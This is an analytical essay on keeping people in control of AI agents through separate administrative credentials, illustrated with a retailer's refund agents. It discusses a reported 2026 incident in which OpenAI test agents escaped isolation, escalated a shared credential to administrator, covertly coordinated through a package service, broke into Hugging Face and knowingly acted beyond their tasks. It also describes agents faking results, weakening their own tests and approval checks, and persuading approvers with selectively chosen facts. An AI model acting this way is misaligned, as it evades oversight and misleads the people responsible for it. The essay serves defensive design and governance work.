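- A paused agent failed at its next request, and every enforcement point confirmed the stop within a minute.
- A queued refund from the paused agent didn't go through, even after the agent regained its access.
- Both emergency accounts worked within the past 90 days, and each sign-in produced an alert.
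- A named person has signed and dated the results and is responsible for the next test.

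## How far the separation keeps people in control

If the retailer completes its acceptance checklist, an agent that tries to raise its own refund limit will fail. The claim that this keeps people in control of the agents rests on three premises:

1. The configuration fixes what each agent has the authority to do.
2. Changing the configuration takes credentials that no agent has.
3. The people who hold those credentials judge each change for themselves.

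If all of these are true, an agent's authority changes only when people decide to change it. But this is only part of human authority, which for Surapani and colleagues means that a person can delegate a bounded task, see what the agent did with that authority, intervene while the work is under way and contest the result afterwards. Separate credentials mainly protect the bounds on the task. If an agent wrongly refuses a customer's refund, the customer still needs a person to appeal to, which privilege tiers don't provide.

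### What OpenAI's agents changed in 2026

An incident in the summer of 2026 severely tested the premises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models, during internal cybersecurity tests, got round the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* also reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

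OpenAI's agents changed settings during testing. According to the company's technical report of August 2026, the agents downloaded software through a shared package service, and many test runs used the same credential for it. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in the service to turn that ordinary credential into an administrator's. One agent created a lasting account, and by 4 July agents had installed extensions that let them run commands on the service. Staff then found other configuration changes. On 19 July, agents regained administrator authority and extended it to the underlying servers, where they created network equipment that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. The next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

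These settings belonged to the package service and the cloud systems around the agents, and none of them was a list of what an agent may do. The closure procedure is useful for such systems. A service between agents and the internet determines what they can reach, so control of it belongs in the highest tier.

In the break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents didn't first have to change a setting to reach the internet, according to OpenAI. OpenAI had taken the compromised package service offline on 5 July, withdrawn the agents' credentials and removed the shared credential from new work. From 8 July, agents reached the internet through another previously unknown flaw in the service. They then broke into Hugging Face using login tokens that other people had accidentally published, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own software.

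The evidence about the changed settings comes only from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dealt mostly with the week from 7 to 13 July. METR did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure or try to confirm OpenAI's report.

Better separation could have prevented some of this. If the package service had accepted administrative requests only from a network the agents couldn't reach, the flaw in June would have been much harder to use. OpenAI took a similar approach in its repairs, blocking the vulnerable paths and restricting the types of request that agents could send. A separate credential for each run would have let staff cut off one run without disturbing the others, though the flaw might have worked with any of those credentials. No arrangement of tiers at OpenAI could have withdrawn the tokens that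 strangers had published or repaired Hugging Face's software.

### Harm within existing authority

The configuration fixes which requests the enforcement point will allow, but agents may use those requests in ways nobody considered. OpenAI meant its test agents to work in isolation, but they could create folders in the package service because installing software required it. They used the folder names to write to each other, which required no new permission. METR counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

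METR found that by communicating, the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. The agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined it anyway.

The retailer's agents could lose it up to 200,000 pounds a day in refunds without making one forbidden request. A cap on their combined daily refunds would be more useful than the usual response of narrowing their authority further, because a lower limit per order would also stop legitimate refunds. If the agents normally refund 60,000 pounds a day in total, a daily cap of 80,000 pounds would reduce the largest possible loss by 60 per cent and rarely affect a customer. Surapani and colleagues call such limits aggregation bounds and list them among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.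 They are easy to set for money, which the platform can add up, but much harder to set for misleading replies or for pieces of personal data that are harmless until someone combines them.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment is the match between what a model pursues and what people want from it. Privilege tiers limit the damage a mismatch can do, but they don't improve the match, and they can't prevent damage that agents can do with the permissions they need for their ordinary work.

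However, configuration affects how agents behave as well as what they may do. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites preliminary experiments by OpenAI in which models' tendency to attack systems outside their task was lower by more than a factor of 100 with the software and instructions used in its products than in its research tests. OpenAI designed that evaluation after the incident and ran it on its own models, so the factor may not apply elsewhere. Even a tenth of that effect would matter when deciding who may edit an agent's standing instructions.

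### Credentials that agents didn't have at the start

As far as OpenAI's account shows, no test agent had an administrator's credential for the package service on 25 June, but one had it a day later. A survey of who holds which credential shows only who holds them at the time. For the separation to keep people in control, agents must continue to lack administrators' credentials even while they look for ways to get them.

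The retailer's test matrix has the same weakness. Its 108 checks send requests that someone thought of in advance, but the OpenAI agents succeeded with requests that the software's developers had not foreseen. More checks would help a little, but less than a second barrier that fails for different reasons. For example, a network rule could block agents from the control plane even if they present a root administrator's key.

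Removing an intruder's accounts may not restore the separation either. The agents that regained administrator authority on 19 July ran on a different model from the earlier agents and belonged to a separate test. They used material the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, which included what they needed to produce new administrator credentials. OpenAI notes that agents with this ability didn't need to maintain access to the system. After such an incident, the retailer would have to replace the key that signs credentials, because an intruder who had the key could make new credentials after the old ones were deleted.

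The boundary can fail because of software flaws, but also because an agent wrote it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers all kinds of code, so it can't show how much of the code that restrains agents was written by one. But agents are increasingly writing that code too. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* notes that leading coding agents now generate parts of the software and configuration that surround them, and describes a team at OpenAI that built a product of about a million lines without writing any by hand.

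The closure procedure already puts deployment in the highest tier, so an agent may write a new enforcement point but can't put it into service. A defender of the separation can therefore argue that authorship doesn't matter as long as people control what the platform installs. That control depends on people reviewing the code, though, and they read code far more slowly than agents write it. If the retailer's agents produced 20,000 lines a week and a developer could review 200 lines an hour, a full review would take 100 hours a week.

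The retailer can make review manageable by keeping the enforcement point small, as Anderson's reference monitor requires. If only 100 lines of it change in a week, careful review takes half an hour. A person should also write the expected answers in the test matrix. An agent that misunderstood a rule when writing the code would probably misunderstand it again when writing the test, and the test would pass.

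### Administrators who don't stop or don't read

People at OpenAI had the authority to halt the agents well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test that was using the package service to communicate and reach other systems, and the staff on call advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. OpenAI took the service offline eight days later, after the agents had overloaded it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

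OpenAI fairly points out that the signals are clearer in hindsight, and cybersecurity tests produce strange network activity even when they work properly. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents also didn't yet understand how important the message board was. Still, a person with the right credential and a correct alert chose to let the agents continue. The retailer could require operators to justify letting an agent continue, rather than justify stopping it. If an agent's login performs any administrative act, the platform should pause the agent automatically, and an operator should have to write down a reason before resuming it.

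Approving a change without reading it breaks the premise less visibly, and the experiments on approval fatigue suggest this is common. Persuasion is harder to detect because the approver does read the request. An agent can persuade without lying. Agent 17 could truthfully report that 60 customers waited two days last week for refunds above the limit, and that 50 of them complained. If it left out that 20 of the claims were fraudulent, Ruth might raise the limit after careful thought. The record would show a human decision, even though the agent had chosen the facts it was based on.

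Having trusted code select the figures, as it does for the approval page, reduces this risk, and so does asking someone who never works with the agents. Neither removes it, because administrators learn most of what they know about agents' work from summaries, which agents increasingly write. METR's investigators, for example, had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

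### Who checks the root administrators

The conclusion that people decide leaves open which people do. If Ruth and Daniel agree to raise the refund limit for a friend, the retailer loses the money even though the right people hold every credential and both approvals are genuine. Strengthening the top tier against agents makes this worse in one respect, because fewer people can then reverse what the root administrators do.

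The finance director is a partial safeguard, since her nightly copy of the log would reveal a corrupt change. She should also be able to have a root administrator's login cancelled through the cloud provider or the retailer's board, because otherwise she can only complain to the people who made the change.

At an AI developer, the equivalent check has to come from outside. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. In a current example of outside review, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts and, after they pointed out gaps, invited them back twice and provided more data.

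But OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, and it could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its findings and says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Even so, an investigation that needs its subjects' consent is a weak check on anyone determined to hide something. The retailer can do better cheaply by giving an outside auditor access to the log under a contract that the root administrators can't cancel.

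### Agents that improve by revising themselves

A complete ban on self-revision could prevent useful improvements, because much of an agent's configuration concerns how it works and has little to do with its authority. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that use the results of past runs to revise an agent's instructions, memory and code while the model stays the same. On a test of spreadsheet tasks, one such method raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, from about 30 to 78 per cent. The much larger GPT-5.5 reached 76 per cent when researchers optimised only its written instructions for the task. The two approaches weren't matched for cost, but the smaller model's gain of about 48 percentage points is still substantial.

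The method gave the model better previews of spreadsheets, checks on its output and ways to recover when a tool failed. An agent can have all of these without wider permissions.

The benefit of letting agents build tools is less certain. In a simulated office task described by Wei and colleagues, a coding agent wrote its own tools for looking up and summarising data. This cut its tool calls on the first task from 13 to 3, but the task took 55 per cent longer. A separate set of figures from the same demonstration shows the agent saving time from the second task onwards, though the two sets differ on how much extra time the first task took.

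Instead of banning revisions, a platform can demand evidence for them. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let agents propose new working rules for themselves after a failure. Software outside the agent's control then reruns up to three cases that failed and up to two that previously went well, with the new rule in force. Each measure of performance runs from 0 to 1. The software keeps the rule if it meets both of these conditions:

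improvement on the target measure ≥ 0.05 in at least one failed case

change in every measure > −0.05 in every case

Across 16 test runs, agents proposed 2,306 rules and the software kept 1,244. It rejected 383 after rerunning old cases. Of those, 211 (55 per cent) had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. An agent that judged its own rules only by whether they fixed the failure would have kept all 211. The true number of harmful rules may be higher, since each check covered at most two cases that had gone well.

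The agents' work improved only slightly. Average scores rose in all 16 runs, but the increase was statistically clear in only two, and the cost was 72 per cent higher. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test agents that kept every rule they proposed, so it's unclear from the experiment how much of the gain came from the checking.

Five cases are also very few. Wei and colleagues derive a bound that shows how many a strict test would need. If a platform compares K proposals in each of T rounds on m fresh, independent tasks, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true change in the error rate is no more than

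measured change + √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

The platform should accept a revision only if this sum is below zero. Suppose the retailer considers one revision a week for a year and wants 95 per cent confidence, so that K = 1, T = 52 and δ = 0.05. To accept a revision that cuts errors by five percentage points, it needs m > 2 ln(1,040) / 0.05², or about 5,560 test orders for each decision. With five tasks, the square root alone is about 1.67, which exceeds the largest possible improvement, so no revision could pass. A less cautious statistical test would need fewer cases, but almost certainly more than five.

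Rules that pass their checks individually can also do harm together. In one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, the agent's advantage over an unmodified copy fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while its collection grew from 13 rules to 70, each of which had passed its own check. The software also retested the whole collection on stored cases, but only for drops of at least 0.05. This decline was smaller and spread over many tasks.

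Successive changes can also weaken an agent's limits. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* calls this progressive envelope degradation and gives the example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool write permission, then turns off the approval requirement for that tool. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one may approve all three changes. The retailer should compare the current settings with the last configuration that someone reviewed as a whole.

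### Evidence of improvement doesn't justify more authority

Evidence that a change improves performance shouldn't decide whether an agent's authority changes. Suppose a refund agent proposes to stop asking for photographs of damaged goods. It would close more cases faster and its customers would be happier, so the rule could pass any test that measures completed work. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that their check covers only task reliability and assumes the agent isn't trying to defeat it. The check also depends on the agent being unable to edit the evaluator, the stored cases or the record of accepted rules. Evidence-gated revision therefore needs credential separation and can't replace it.

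Wei and colleagues offer a rule that addresses authority directly: "creating capabilities must not confer authority". An agent may write a program that recognises cracked kettles in photographs, but the program can do only what the agent could already do. The retailer could extend this to shared tools. When agent 23 uses a tool that agent 17 wrote, the platform would apply:

tool's authority = author's authority ∩ caller's authority

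Agent 17 then can't use the tool to borrow agent 23's permissions, or lend its own.

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates the infrastructure a system provides, including permission boundaries and validators, from the code that agents create as they work, such as temporary tools and reusable skills. This distinction helps in applying Wei and colleagues' rule. Agents can freely revise their own tools and skills, but changes to the permission boundaries still go to root administrators.

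| Approach | What an agent may do without a person's approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on self-revision | Its assigned work, with fixed instructions and tools | Agents repeat known mistakes until a person corrects them |
| Evidence-gated revision (Tayebati and colleagues) | Keep a working rule that improves results without measured damage | A rule that weakens a safeguard can improve the measured results |
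| No authority from new capabilities (Wei and colleagues) | Write and use tools under its existing permissions | New tools can combine existing permissions in harmful ways |

OpenAI's message board is an example of the weakness in the last row, because the agents built a new capability using only permissions they already had. Wei and colleagues list checking combined behaviour among the open problems, and warn that a workaround one team's agent has learned may spread to teams with different permissions.

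For refund agents, a ban is reasonable because the job changes little and a person can update the instructions each month. A research or coding agent would lose much more under a ban. It could use the other two approaches together, with each revision kept only if evidence shows it is good enough and a fixed rule preventing any revision from widening the agent's authority.

### What official bodies ask for

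NIST has so far asked questions about agent authorization in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February that invited comments until 2 April on a possible demonstration project. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to bind an agent's identity to a person's when that person must approve its actions, and how to make logs tamper-proof. They also ask whether policies can change automatically when an agent gains access to new tools. They do not ask who should be able to change those policies, which is what privilege tiers determine.

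The paper imposes no requirements. Its authors plan a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products, which will at first cover only agents inside organisations. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of Galluzzo's conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Galluzzo is due to explain on 10 November 2026 how the responses have shaped the planned project.

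The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on only some systems. For those it classes as high-risk, it requires technical documentation that includes any changes planned in advance (Article 11), automatic logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14). Providers must design these systems so that their overseers can understand the systems' limits, resist the tendency to rely on them too much, override their output and stop them.

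The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An agent that refunds kettles probably isn't high-risk, but one that screened the retailer's job applicants would be.

Article 14 concerns people who watch a system in use, and the retailer's operators, who can pause any agent, come close to what it describes. The article doesn't prescribe tiers of administrative credentials, so a provider could give its overseers a good stop button and still let a developer loosen the agent's limits with an ordinary login. The overseers would then find it hard to understand what the agent can do, which Article 14 requires, because its limits would have changed without their knowledge.
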